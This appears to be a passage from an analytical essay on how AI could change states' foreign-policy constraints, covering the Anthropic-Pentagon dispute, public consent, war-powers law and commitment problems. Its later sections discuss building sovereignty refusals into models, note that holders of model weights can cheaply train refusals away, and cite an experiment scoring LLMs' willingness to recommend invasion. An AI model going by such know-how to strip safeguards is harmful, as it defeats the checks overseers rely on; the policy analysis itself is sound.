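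In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. According to the court, the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

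Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk, which can shut a firm out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

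The government objected to a private firm limiting what the armed forces could do. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, in a post quoted by MeriTalk, said that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". WFMD reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, but he defended the exceptions, arguing that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance and that the technology was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

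Both positions have some merit. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, so a firm's veto is a poor substitute for a legislature's. But if Congress has not considered what AI makes possible, many uses that nobody voted to allow may count as "lawful".

The courts have divided, partly because the government used two different statutes. In August 2026 the District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent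 it from performing national security tasks. That ruling lets the department exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' defence work, but not from the rest of the government.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

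Whatever the final judgment, the dispute suggests that one company's refusal is a weak obstacle to a government's wider aims abroad. Anthropic's terms already allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The two remaining bans concerned Americans at home and autonomous weapons. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The weapons ban could matter a good deal in a future war, but it would have left most instruments of foreign policy available.

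The limits were also hard to enforce. The California court found that Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how the department used its model. A restriction trained into the model would be harder to get around, which worried the appeals court's majority. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while it phased the system out. A six-month delay would matter in a fast-moving crisis, but it is much shorter than the decades that Seward's plans had to wait.

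War weakens the check further, because courts are most likely to defer to the executive when it is already using force abroad. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the danger of judges managing the department's supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

A company would have more influence if its model were far better than any other, or if all the leading companies refused together. There are signs of the first. The California court observed that the government kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and was discussing collaboration on the company's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas. But a lead large enough to give a company a real veto would also give the government its strongest reason to compel the company or take it over.

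Chinese firms are probably less able to refuse their government than firms in a democracy. Beraja and colleagues mention the detention of Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, as evidence that even the most successful entrepreneurs are exposed to the state. They also found that firms benefited from selling to the security services. Firms produced about 49 percent more software within two years of their first politically motivated contract, and became three times as likely to start exporting. If companies slow governments down, they may slow a democracy more than an autocracy that can threaten and reward them freely.

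American companies also have reasons to cooperate. In RAND's scenario, the leading firm goes to the government for help, and the participants discuss offering it money, energy and data. A firm that needed them would have a strong incentive to accept the government's terms of use. That deal could give leaders access to the best AI quickly, although Congress would still have to appropriate any new public money it required.

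## Whether leaders would need less public consent

An AI company that refuses to supply its models may delay a government by months. Taxpayers, soldiers and voters have delayed governments for much longer, because states could do little abroad without them. If AI systems could earn the money for a war, fight it and do its paperwork, leaders might need far fewer people to agree to it.

An AI windfall could make public consent less of a constraint on leaders in two ways. Leaders might no longer have to ask for it, because nobody whose help they needed could refuse. Or they might still have to ask, but get consent more easily because the war would burden the public so little. In that case, elections and legislatures could continue exactly as before but restrain leaders much less.

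### What governments needed from their people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a state serves its people largely because it depends on them. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers, and the political scientist Margaret Levi, who showed that even tax collection relies on most people complying willingly. A state that needs skilled workers and a motivated army has reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Dictatorships also depend on people to staff their police.

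Kulveit and colleagues focus on how states treat their own citizens. The effects on foreign policy in this table are an inference from their account.

| Role | What the government gets | How people can hold back its foreign policy |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Money | Resist or evade a war tax |
| Soldiers | People to fight and occupy | Refuse to enlist, desert or disobey |
| Officials | Plans, supplies and records | Delay, leak or resign |
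| Voters | Office | Elect someone else |

Voting differs from the other three in that a government needs votes only because the law requires them, whereas it needs taxes and soldiers to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this practical need may do more than elections to keep states responsive, and that people overlook it because every state so far has had it.

The American case offers little evidence about how much the public constrained leaders. State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, so the Senate that frustrated Seward did not answer directly to voters.

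### Why AI might loosen the public's hold

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI takes over work that only people could do before. It requires no sudden leap in AI and no plot by the machines. In the case of the state, they describe three changes:

- AI companies' profits replace wages as the main source of tax, so the government has less reason to keep its people productive and content.
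- Machines replace police and soldiers who might have refused an order, and better surveillance lets the government stop protests before they grow.
- AI drafts and interprets more of the law, which could become too complicated for citizens to use against the state.

Drago and Laine make a similar argument about money in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. They start from the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Such a government gains little by educating its people, because better schools don't produce more oil, and people who pay little tax have little to bargain with. The "intelligence curse" is the same problem with AI as the resource. They expect it to be worse than the oil version, because oil runs out and needs people to manage it, while AI keeps improving and could replace people in the economy, the army and the civil service.

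One proposed indicator is where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. By this measure, the United States is still far from being a rentier state. Taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of its government's revenue in 2024, and 46 percent of Britain's, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* If American employment taxes fell by half and AI companies made up the difference, workers would still supply about a third of government revenue.

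The public's hold on leaders through taxes on wages would probably weaken late, because revenue can't shift from wages to AI profits until AI has replaced a great many workers. Danish evidence from 2023 and 2024 showed no significant effect of AI on pay. The government would also have to succeed in taxing the profits, or it could end up poorer.

The need for soldiers may fall sooner, since armies are already buying drones. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which advanced AI and robots mean that a country's military power no longer depends on the size of its population. Elites then no longer need the masses and undo the reforms of the twentieth century. In the same scenario, growth never takes off, and output may shrink as machines replace people. A government could therefore stop needing public consent without having an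 AI windfall to spend.

Weapons have changed the balance of power between rulers and people before. Drago and Laine retell an example from a study by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely. Military AI could have either effect. An army that depends on a few enormous data centres would concentrate power, but cheap drones that any workshop could assemble might spread it.

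Leaders might not gain the influence that the public loses. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, and they warn that both politicians and citizens could lose control of important decisions. A president in that position might need nobody's consent but still have little say over foreign policy.

### From a weaker public to wider aims

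Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, worry about lost rights, poverty and repression at home. Neither group argues that a state that no longer depended on its people would have larger ambitions abroad. That conclusion requires a further assumption, that the public had been keeping the state's aims small.

The public has sometimes restrained leaders, but it has also pushed governments into wars, and a government that needed its people less could ignore calls for war as easily as calls for peace. The argument that needing less consent would shorten the delay is strongest where leaders want something abroad that the public won't pay for or die for.

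The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *Taxing Wars* (2018) that American leaders came to prefer borrowing to war taxes, and that this weakened the public's control because people no longer felt the cost of a war while it was being fought. Another political scientist, Jonathan Caverley, argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that when a democracy fights with expensive equipment instead of conscripts, and richer people pay most of the tax, the average voter shares the benefits of force but pays less than an equal share of the cost. Such a voter can sensibly support more force than a conscript or an equal taxpayer would. On Caverley's account, leaders don't deceive or bypass the public, which consents because it benefits from the arrangement.

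A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this might work with AI. Suppose a campaign abroad costs an average of $400 per household, and a typical household values the goal at $300 and would pay $150 to avoid the risk to its own country's soldiers. The household supports the campaign if its own total cost, including the $150 for risk, is below $300.

| How the state pays and fights | Money lost | Cost of risk to soldiers | Total | Supports it? |
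|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes, human soldiers | $400 | $150 | $550 | No |
| Typical household pays a quarter of the average, human soldiers | $100 | $150 | $250 | Yes |
| Equal taxes, machines | $400 | $0 | $400 | No |
| AI companies pay, machines | $0 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| AI companies' taxes would otherwise go to households in equal shares, machines | $400 | $0 | $400 | No |

Replacing soldiers with machines would change this household's mind only if it also made the campaign cheaper. Having AI companies pay for the campaign would change it too, unless the household had a claim on that money. If a government pays its citizens a regular share of AI revenue, spending abroad reduces their payments, and they will notice the loss much as they would notice a tax. How much leaders need public consent may therefore depend less on who pays the tax than on who is entitled to the revenue.

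### What rentier states did with their freedom

Norway shows that this kind of claim can survive great resource wealth. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 a person, when Drago and Laine wrote. They attribute Norway's success to the stable democracy and capable, honest civil service it had before it found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states which were already fairly democratic did not.

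Dictatorships with similar incomes have diverged too. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by threats to the ruler, since a dictator who fears a revolt has a reason to share the money.

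These studies measured democracy and welfare, not ambition abroad, but rentier states have differed just as much in their ambitions. Iraq used its oil wealth to build a huge army and invaded Kuwait in 1990, while Norway invested its oil money in foreign shares. A government that doesn't depend on taxpayers can evidently pursue wide aims, but it won't necessarily do so.

Drago and Laine doubt that AI states would follow the better examples. They consider Norway's path narrow, and note that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. They also expect AI surveillance and drones to protect dictators from the kind of revolt that made Oman's ruler generous. Their objection is strong for dictatorships but weaker for the United States, which, like Norway, would already have elections, courts and a large civil service when it received its windfall, although these institutions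 may be in worse condition than Norway's were.

An oil state sells its oil abroad, so its government depends on foreign customers even when it doesn't depend on its citizens. If an AI state earned much of its money from foreign users, threatening their countries could cost it revenue. Foreign buyers would then have gained some of the influence over its foreign policy that its own public had lost.

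### Drones, casualties and public opinion

Simmons-Edler and colleagues claim that machine armies make wars politically easier to start, which assumes that people dislike casualties more than they dislike war. James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested this assumption with survey experiments on Americans, reported in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). In such experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a proposed operation and compare how many people support each. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones affect support for using force, but in a more qualified way than critics of drones had assumed.

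Their experiments concerned remotely piloted drones. For AI, the best recent data come from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Taiwan and Germany, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved.

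People in every country rated the lethal uses lower than the others, and the fully autonomous lethal system lowest of all, but even that system wasn't broadly unpopular. Its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale from 1 to 7, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5.) Jungherr and colleagues described the system as defensive, and they expect an offensive one would have met more opposition from people who object to such weapons on principle.

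The best predictor of support for military AI was a person's general opinion of AI. Each extra point on a scale of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point on a scale of hawkishness. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no association with support across the six uses combined, though it was associated with lower support for the autonomous lethal system. People who saw more risks in AI, including unemployment, were slightly more supportive of military AI, by 0.10 points. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see a dangerous technology as one their own country must have.

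If an AI boom convinces people that the technology is good for them, they may become more comfortable with armies using it. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't establish that the first attitude causes the second. They also judged whether particular tools were appropriate, but didn't say whether they would support a war fought with them. Someone could approve of a robot that defends the border but oppose sending it into another country.

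A government might also ask AI systems how much public support a war needs. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) presented OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with five fictional wars, varying seven conditions, such as the chance of victory and the expected number of deaths. He ran each of the 640 combinations 100 times and asked for a score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the model would definitely invade. Raising domestic support from 25 to 65 percent added 25.6 points, slightly more than a high chance of victory did. Expecting at least 10,000 military deaths in the first month, instead of at most 1,000, lowered the score by only 7.6 points.

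Chupilkin then repeated one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence, with four other models.

| Model | Average score | Effect of high domestic support | Effect of high military deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | +26.4 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | +18.7 | −16.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | +13.5 | −5.6 |

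For these two conditions, the effects ran in the same direction across the five models but varied in size, though he calls the results remarkably consistent. GPT-4o almost always refused to invade, so public support could hardly change its score, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded nearly as strongly to deaths on its own side as to public support. All five models are also much less capable than those governments could use in late 2026.

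A more important limit for the question of consent is that Chupilkin set deaths and public support separately, so a scenario could combine few deaths with little support, or many deaths with strong support. In real politics, fewer deaths would presumably raise support. The small direct effect of deaths therefore doesn't show that machine soldiers would make little difference. At most, the experiment suggests that an AI adviser might remind a leader about public opinion even when the leader no longer needed money or soldiers from the public, but the leader wouldn't have to listen.

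### A legal check that counts soldiers at risk

American law links the need for consent to the danger soldiers face. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. Congress did not define "hostilities", and presidents' lawyers have interpreted the word based on the danger to American troops.

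The leading example is Libya, where in 2011 President Obama kept American forces in a NATO air campaign past the 60-day limit without approval from Congress. Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, defended this to the Senate as the State Department's legal adviser. He argued that the mission and the military means were limited, that American forces faced little danger and that there was little risk of escalation. There were no American ground troops or casualties, and nobody was exchanging fire with American units. He relied on a reading that government lawyers had given Congress in 1975, under which "hostilities" meant that American units were actively exchanging fire with an enemy.

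By then American warplanes had struck Libyan air defences about 60 times and drones had fired missiles about 30 times, according to New York Times figures cited by The American Prospect. The government accepted that this was an "armed conflict", as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, but not that it was "hostilities". Senator Bob Corker replied that by this reasoning "we could drop a nuclear bomb on Tripoli" without being involved in hostilities.

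Koh limited his argument to the facts of Libya, where NATO led the operation and the United Nations had authorised it. He did not claim that the safety of American troops was enough by itself. Leaders of both parties in Congress had also accepted that the campaign was legal. The reporter Charlie Savage told PBS that officials had for a time considered giving up armed drones after the deadline to strengthen their case. They apparently still thought a drone strike could count as hostilities.

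Fourteen years later, in 2025, the Trump administration relied partly on drones to argue that its attacks on boats it suspected of carrying drugs were not hostilities. As the 60-day limit approached, an official said the strikes did not endanger American troops because drones launched from naval ships carried them out (Euronews, 2025). An official told reporters that the law applied to "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way", according to the Daily Herald. The administration did not plan to ask Congress for approval or for more time. None of Koh's points about NATO and the United Nations applied, so the argument depended much more on the safety of American troops.

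Critics reject that reading. Finucane, in *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, calls it "incorrect and dangerous". FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, argues that the framers gave presidents only a limited power to defend the country, regardless of the risk to American troops. It cites a 1973 House report that extended "hostilities" to confrontations in which nobody had yet fired a shot. Koh argued in 2011, however, that the report gave no clear guidance on the word's meaning. If courts continue to stay out of the dispute, a president's own lawyers will usually settle it.

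Proposed reforms might not fix the problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines the War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, a bill that Congress never passed. It would have covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might involve no service members and end within hours. Covert action is even harder for Congress to control, because a president can sometimes notify only eight of its leaders. A law based on damage to the target, rather than danger to the attacker, would be harder to avoid by using machines.

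But American presidents already use force without Congress's approval, even when it puts American personnel at risk. Ruhl (2026) recounts in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* that piloted bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that the Senate then voted 53 to 47 against requiring approval for further attacks. The president attacked Iran again about seven months later, and Iran retaliated across the region. AI would therefore weaken Congress's check on starting a war less than the Constitution's text suggests. It may have a larger effect on how long wars last, because under the government's reading of the 60-day limit, a campaign that never exposes Americans to enemy fire could go on for years without the limit applying.

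### Elections and angry voters

Even if a government took all its revenue from AI companies and fought only with machines, voters could still remove it over a war they disliked. Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't settle what a society will do, because governments and cultures have a lot of inertia. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue but matter less, and that a government which needed its people for nothing else would find it easier to take away their rights. Both could be right at different times. Elections could protect the public for some years or decades, then fail if nobody maintained them.

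AI may also make voters harder to ignore at first. Dorrell expects popular resistance if many people lose their jobs, and quotes the economist Tyler Cowen predicting "a massive fight" once AI visibly changes the world. American dockworkers and Hollywood writers have already won limits on automation by striking. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so pressure from strikes would be strongest early and then fade. But unemployed people can still vote, and a large number of them would want money for themselves. A government that had to support them would have less left for foreign policy, at least until the AI windfall was large enough to cover both.

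A public with more influence won't necessarily use it to restrain the state. Dorrell notes that just over 30 percent of Germans were unemployed in 1933, when Hitler took power. The Nazis had become the largest party in parliament through elections, and the government they formed pursued some of the most far-reaching aims of any state in modern history.

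## Whether a benign leading state could bind itself in advance

A state's aims can change completely when a new government takes office, as Germany's did in 1933. If AI also removes the obstacles that would have slowed that government, other countries will have less time to prepare. A leading state with modest aims might therefore want to bind itself to them before its windfall arrives. That would be a precommitment, a step that penalizes a later change or makes it impossible. To reassure rivals, the precommitment would also have to be a credible commitment, a promise they believe the state will keep when the time comes.

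Even if the state's present leaders are sincere, they can't know whether keeping the promise will suit them once their country is far stronger, and they can't guarantee that their successors will honor it.

### Why rivals may doubt a sincere promise

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of its answers is that a state may be unable to commit to a settlement because no higher authority can enforce it. In Fearon's model, each government knows exactly what the other wants, and neither's motives change, whereas theories of the security dilemma usually attribute conflict to uncertainty about other states' motives.

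Imagine two states, A and B, dividing a prize worth 1 a year. Each values next year's share at 0.9 of this year's, so the prize is worth 10 in total. State A has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, but from next year its chance will be 80 percent. War would cost B 1. (These numbers are invented.)

If B fights now, it can expect half of the 10, minus 1, which is 4. If it waits, A will demand nine tenths of the prize every year from then on, since a tenth is the least that B would accept instead of fighting. Even if A gives B the whole prize this year, waiting is worth only 1.9 to B, so B attacks. An equal split forever would have been worth 5 to each, more than either could expect from war, but A has no way to bind itself to it.

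More generally, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of victory before and after its rise, c is the cost of war to B, and δ is the value of next year's share relative to this year's. In the example, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.01.

B attacks the rising state A because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger, not because it fears that A will invade. Fearon reads the 1991 Gulf War this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it would have had a lot of bargaining power over the United States if it had dominated the oil trade. A well-meaning state that led in AI could alarm its rivals in the same way, just by bargaining as hard as its new strength allowed.

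Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces the trouble to shifts in power that are both large and fast. A rising state can try to buy off a rival that is about to lose ground, but in any one year it can't hand over more than the whole prize. A slow rise lets it keep making concessions along the way, while a sudden one may leave it unable to offer enough in time. When states care a great deal about the future, Powell's condition for war becomes

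Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of victory and d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause one. If war would destroy half, no increase is large enough. Nuclear weapons might therefore keep the peace through an AI windfall even if nobody believed the leader's promises, as long as its rivals' weapons remained usable.

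*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the years before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

### How power and leaders change

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. The promise would rule out only trampling, meaning threats to a rival's survival. The United States could keep it while demanding better trade terms, new bases or a say in which technologies other countries build. Even if rivals fully believed the promise, most American aims could still grow.

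The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to deter a state today may be trivial once its power has grown. Suppose a state would gain 5 by breaking a promise and lose 10 in penalties, so it keeps its word. After an AI windfall, it would gain 50 by breaking the same promise and still lose only 10, leaving it 40 better off. Only a penalty above 50 would now deter it. If its whole national income was 40 when it made the promise, it could not have posted a bond of more than 50.

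The leader's good behaviour before the windfall is also limited evidence of how it would behave afterwards. It may have respected its neighbours because they could hurt it, and a rival can't tell from its record what it would do if they couldn't.

The type shift problem is that a state's aims may change. In game theory, a player's "type" is what it privately wants, and most models of promises hold it fixed. But governments lose elections, and leaders who stay in office can develop new ambitions, perhaps because dominance has become possible. Suppose each of five successive governments has a 10 percent chance of dropping the aim of restraint. The chance that the aim survives all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Raising that to 0.9 would require cutting each government's chance of dropping it to about 2 percent.

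The constant 10 percent chance is probably too simple. The chance might fall if institutions developed that made the promise easier to keep, or rise if temptation grew with power. If the five governments' chances of dropping the aim were 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, the probability that all five kept it would be only 0.40, and most of the danger would come under the last two governments, when the state was strongest.

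In a formal appendix, Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival would tolerate. The rival can fight a preventive war now, at a cost of c, or wait. If it waits, there is a probability p that a restrained leader turns aggressive and exploits its advantage, which would cost the rival a larger amount, V. The rival waits only if

p ≤ c/V

Suppose war would do the rival 30 units of harm and losing its independence would do it 100. It will then accept up to a 30 percent chance of betrayal. If five governments each have a 10 percent chance of betraying it, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent, so the rival attacks. At 5 percent each, the chance is 23 percent, so it waits.

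This condition assumes that a government will exploit its lead if it turns aggressive. But in Patell and Guest's own model of public promises, a penalty larger than the gain deters aggressive governments as well as restrained ones. A change of aims is therefore dangerous mainly when the penalty has already become too small, which the power shift problem leads us to expect.

Real rivals would also be less certain than the ones in the model. They might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, or that it would last. If the rival in the example gave the United States only an even chance of gaining such an advantage, the 41 percent risk would fall to about 20 percent, and the rival would wait. Patell and Guest think it is hard to make a promise of restraint credible when everyone expects American dominance, but much more feasible under this kind of uncertainty.

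### Promises, payments and laws

Some devices for making restraint credible punish a breach, while others try to make one impossible. The table compares them on three practical tests, drawing partly on Patell and Guest and partly on inference.

| Device | What it binds | Who could undo it | How rivals could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Leaders' reputations | Any later leader | Compare conduct with the pledge |
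| Sunk cost | Nothing after payment | Nobody needs to | Observe the spending |
| Chips held abroad | Part of the state's computing power | The state, by seizing or replacing them | Count the chips abroad and estimate those at home |
| Legislative control | The executive's legal authority | A later legislature, or an executive that evades it | Read the law, though not the secret programmes |
| Sovereignty rules in AI models | What the models will help with | Whoever can retrain them | Test the models and search for hidden ones |
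| Hardware limits | What particular chips can run | A state that can make unrestricted chips | Inspect the chips and search for others |
| Defence-only weapons | When or where weapons can fire | Armed forces that alter or replace them | Inspect the arsenal |

Public pledges are the easiest to make. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A leader who broke such a promise might lose standing with voters or foreign governments, which political scientists call audience costs. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by cooperating less next time, but a state strong enough to dominate them might not need their cooperation.

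The United States would still lose something by breaking its pledges. Ruling over hostile countries could be less attractive than leading a prosperous world that accepted American leadership, and a survey experiment that Patell and Guest cite suggests that the risk of damage to a state's reputation can make its assurances credible. But they think these losses would probably be too small to make pledges credible on their own.

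A sunk cost is a payment the state makes now and never gets back. In other settings it can reveal how much a government cares about something. Here it can't show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state has more reason to pay. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the leading state 20, and that exploiting a decisive advantage would gain it 50 if it is aggressive. A restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 70, since it would avoid the war and collect the 50 later, so it would match any payment a restrained state was willing to make.

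Escrow improves on this by having a third party hold valuable assets, which the state gets back only if it keeps its promise. But if the assets are due back on a set date, an aggressive government could wait until it had them and attack the next day. Patell and Guest's most interesting answer is to keep AI chips permanently in another country. The United States would still use the chips remotely to train and run its models, but the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

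This arrangement could also ease the power shift problem. A fixed sum deters less as an economy grows, whereas a fixed share of a country's computing power would grow too. A leader with half its chips abroad would lose half its AI capacity by breaking its commitment, however rich it had become. But the leader might be able to retake the chips by force, or build new ones at home faster than inspectors could count them. By the time it attacked, it might also have finished the weapons research it needed the chips for.

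The host would need to be strong enough to resist American pressure and trustworthy enough not to seize the chips for itself. Few countries are both, and giving one of them this much leverage would be a large concession for a government that treats advanced chips as strategic assets. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept escrow today, and they aren't sure it should.

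Legislative control is more familiar. A Caribbean government may have seen the Senate that frustrated Seward as a protection. Patell and Guest propose requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning a surprise attack designed to prevent retaliation. They would also tighten oversight of the special access programmes that protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons. The defence secretary can currently withhold information about some of these programmes from all but a few members and staff of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest removing that power for weapons that AI helped to create.

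Laws of this kind would make it harder for one president to decide in secret. They wouldn't stop a president and Congress who agreed with each other, and a later Congress could repeal them. Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" alongside international anarchy as a reason bargains fail. Presidents' lawyers can also interpret a statute narrowly, as they have with the war-powers law. A constitutional amendment would be much harder than a statute both to pass and to undo.

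New rules meant to reassure other governments could even frighten them. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote special procedures for AI-designed weapons, a rival might reasonably conclude that the Pentagon expected to have such weapons soon.

### Limits built into machines

A government can repeal a law, so several proposals try to build limits on the state into the technology instead. Patell and Guest call the strongest version a foreclosure guarantee, which would make trampling impossible rather than just discourage it.

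One way a leading state could bind itself is through model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its specification and train its models to refuse requests that would violate that sovereignty. If every American system reliably refused, even an aggressive president would have no AI to help attack another country.

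Making models refuse reliably is still an unsolved technical problem. Users often find ways to make models do things that their developers tried to prevent. A government could find it easier to retrain the model than to trick it, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train the refusals away. The US defence department fought to remove even Anthropic's two fairly narrow restrictions, so it seems unlikely to accept software with a broad veto over foreign policy.

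AI systems also help to build their successors. A model that refused to attack another country might still help to train one that wouldn't refuse. Patell and Guest consider a chain of guarantees in which each system helps to build its successor only if the successor has the same restriction. Such a chain would require control over many generations of AI, and developers can't yet fully control one.

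Hardware limits would restrict what AI systems can do rather than what they are willing to do. Researchers have proposed chips with built-in mechanisms, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, that could enforce such limits, but the technology may take several years to develop. A more serious problem is that an AI with no obvious military abilities could still speed up research in physics or materials, and the armed forces could use the results without further help from the AI. Preventing this might mean giving up much of the science that made the technology valuable.

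A rival would have to check both kinds of limit, confirming that the systems it could inspect were safe and that the United States had no secret ones. Checking for secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country, which few governments would allow an adversary to do. In RAND's collection on the AGI race, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that monitoring one exposes secrets about the other. They propose that a group of leading states and companies should instead make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. If this worked, it would help rivals identify military AI but would not limit what that AI could do.

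Eric Drexler proposed defence-only weapons, or "active shields", in 1987. Such a weapon could fire only after detecting an attack, so its owner couldn't use it to start a war. American nuclear weapons already have locks, called permissive action links, which prevent a launch without authorisation. But the government holds the codes, so these locks restrain individual officers and not the government.

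An active shield would have to restrain the government, which would give the government a motive to deceive it. A government planning a first strike could feed its own weapons false evidence of an incoming attack, while an enemy could hide a real attack so that the weapons stayed locked. Each side would also prefer a test that it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler limit would be geofencing, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area. This requires only the weapon's location, not a judgment about who started the war. But a missile that could never enter a rival's airspace couldn't retaliate against that rival either, so a nuclear power could accept such limits on only part of its arsenal, and the rest would still worry its rivals.

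Patell and Guest also describe automatic degradation, in which evidence of a first strike would trigger the loss of something valuable, such as the power supply to military data centres. The "snapback" rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a rough precedent. If a party to the agreement reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar trigger for AI would give a rival a reason to fake the evidence, and a false alarm could disable the leading state's defences in a crisis.

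Patell and Guest don't expect any single near-term measure to be enough, but they think several together might be. That depends on whether the measures would fail independently. If they did, three safeguards that each had a 50 percent chance of failing would all fail only 12.5 percent of the time. But one determined government could withdraw a pledge, retrain the models and order unrestricted weapons in the same month. The chance of losing all three safeguards would then be close to the chance of electing that government. A decision to keep chips in another country would be harder to reverse, because someone else would hold them.

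### If AI could hold aims fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make institutions extraordinarily stable, which is the reverse of the type shift problem. According to a summary of the paper, also titled *AGI and lock-in*, AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values perfectly. AGI-based institutions could then competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

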